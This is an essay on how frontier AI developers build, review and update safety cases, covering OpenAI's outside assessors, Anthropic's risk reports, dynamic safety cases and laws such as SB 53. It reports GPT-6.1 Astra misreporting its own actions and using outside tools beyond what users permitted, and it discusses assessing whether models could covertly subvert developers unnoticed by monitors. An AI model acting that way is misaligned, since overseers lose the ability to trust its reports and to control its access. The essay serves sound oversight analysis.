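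In November OpenAI described how a model moves from a sealed research environment to use by employees and then to the public, with a safety review required before each move. During research the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet be sure how the model behaves. As the model gets more access, the company relies more on its good behaviour. Subjective grades of honesty and restraint therefore matter most just before release, when containment protects people least.

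The same account is vague about who must approve what. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board, but this does not commit it to sending any particular decision to either. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August, so the standard for approval has been changing while staff write safety cases to meet it.

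### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". The fullest account is thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
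| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task has the form of a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a log without any attempts is weak evidence if a model could plan one unnoticed. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable,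 and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding based on what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

Transluce's work matters most for subjective criteria, because it will examine the alignment tests and see the safety case documents that rely on them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to continue the work for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

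OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. These agreements fall well short of that. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can speak to only some of its staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but thezvi, who praises the choice of assessors, reaches much the same conclusion about access.

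The agreements are still an improvement on the Nimrod arrangement in one respect, because these assessors can run their own tests on the models. QinetiQ's role was to check documents, and it did not always do so.

### Risk reports and internal councils

Anthropic has moved from something like a safety case towards something closer to what Greenblatt wants. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's Risk Reports instead estimate how much risk remains. Their writers can therefore report a significant risk without failing at their task, although the company still has an interest in a low estimate.

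Outsiders have reviewed several of these assessments. METR and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models. Both accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the argument and the evidence. The later review of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment followed the same pattern.

Reviews that assess the argument as well as the conclusion are more useful than simple approval. If the conclusion is right but the argument is weak, the company may reuse the argument for its next model, for which the conclusion could be wrong. But an Anthropic reviewer can only publish criticism, and the company still decides whether to proceed.

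Google DeepMind also keeps approval inside the company. Under its 2025 plan, once a model reached an alert threshold, one or more internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, would review and approve the response. The company's later requirement for safety case reviews gives such councils a better document to read but does not add independent members.

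Another form of review compares companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six categories. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a more diverse group of outside testers. The reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. These grades are expert opinions too, and a company with good procedures can still train a dangerous model, so a high grade cannot replace a safety case.

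### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. It based the decision on two qualities that somebody has to judge. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had got worse at being honest about its own actions and at "scope authorization", which means staying within what the user has permitted. The model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

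Jain named the faults and the model that OpenAI used for comparison. In the account thezvi quotes, she gave no scores, rubric or pass mark, and did not say whether people or models did the grading or how often they agreed. An outsider cannot tell whether deception rose from 1 per cent of tasks to 2 per cent or from 1 per cent to 20. It is also unclear whether the model failed a fixed standard or only compared badly with its predecessor. OpenAI later wrote that it holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests a fixed standard, but Jain described a comparison.

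The missing details matter less for a decision to stop than for a decision to release. A developer has to show that its model is safe, so a credible doubt is enough to justify waiting. If the graders were too harsh and marked clumsy summaries as lies, OpenAI lost some time and revenue, but passing a deceptive model would have harmed its users. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra may have removed some grading errors, but not all. For instance, if GPT-6.1 Astra wrote longer accounts of its work, graders would have had more statements to find fault with.

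The cancellation is only modest evidence that OpenAI would act on subjective grades when doing so was expensive. Altman told CNBC that it was a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding assistant that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety concern. A harder test would be whether OpenAI cancelled a model that customers loved but graders distrusted.

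OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it. To show that the fault was gone, it would need graders that were not used in that training. Outsiders could confirm this only if OpenAI published more than it did in September.

### Which events reopen a safety case

A conventional safety case describes a system at the time of approval. Engineers call a case that nobody reads after that "shelf-ware". In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a "dynamic safety case" for frontier AI, adapting the idea from work on self-driving cars. The developer attaches a measurement and a limit to each important claim and keeps collecting the measurement after release. If the measurement crosses its limit, software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. Staff must then repair the argument or restrict the system.

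Suppose a safety case claims that a filter misses no more than 1 per cent of known attacks. Each week the developer sends 1,000 such attacks through it. A filter that just meets the claim will miss ten on average, and sometimes 12 or 13 by chance. If the developer sets the alarm at 18 misses, that filter will trigger a false alarm about once every year and a half. If a new kind of disguise doubles the true miss rate to 2 per cent, the developer has about a 70 per cent chance of finding out in the first week and about a 91 per cent chance within two. A lower limit would reveal the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

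If graders decide whether an attack got through, a change in the graders or their instructions is also a reason to reopen the safety case. Such a change may make the weekly count of successful attacks jump when the filter has not changed, or keep it level while the filter gets worse.

Other triggers are events that no regular measurement would catch. The following table gives several that developers and AISI have described.

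| Event | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a jailbreak on social media | That the safeguards hold | The incident team rereads the safety case and decides whether they are still sufficient (UK AISI) |
| Staff find a new security flaw | That containment works | OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs at once |
| Nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert | That people can step in quickly enough | The run stops automatically (OpenAI's guidelines) |
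| A serious misalignment incident occurs | That the developer understands how the model behaves | The developer looks for the cause in training and publishes its findings (OpenAI's guidelines) |

A change in a model's capabilities can also trigger an update. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires one if capabilities change materially or if connecting the model to other products raises the risk, and it requires a formal review at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. "Materially" is also open to interpretation, but a developer can reduce disagreement by specifying in advance a test score that will count as a material change. The early company policies that METR compared already called for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, which would supply such scores.

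A safety case may weaken over time even if the developer updates it often, because each small repair can look reasonable to a reviewer who compares it only with the previous version. Periodic review by people who start from the top-level claim and have not seen the earlier approvals would guard against this.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most demanding requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require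 them to hire an auditor or write a safety case.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May partly to meet this law. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. It therefore leaves much of training to the company's voluntary guidelines.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish similar information and report serious incidents. The European code is voluntary, but its signatories must justify to the regulator why a model's risks are acceptable. This is close to a safety case in substance, though the code does not use the term. Compulsory audits are more common for narrower systems. Since 2023, for example, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year.

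OpenAI has called for compulsory national safety rules in the United States. It has also backed two California bills that would make outside review more practical. SB 813 covers infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors. These standards are needed because a company can currently call almost anyone an auditor. The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but companies joined it voluntarily and nobody can enforce it in court.

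Other proposals would make compulsory review harder. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. It would override most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. Under the bill, the federal government could halt a model's training only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order to halt training would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

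Wiblin criticizes the draft bill and relies on a leaked text. If his account is correct, the bill would reverse the presumption behind a safety case. The developer could continue by default, and the government would have to prove the danger with evidence that the developer mostly holds. In Florida, by contrast, the attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until independent parties have approved its safeguards, according to thezvi. That request puts the burden on the developer, but a judge would have to decide it without an agreed standard for what the independent parties should approve.

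Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) reported that the company had proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
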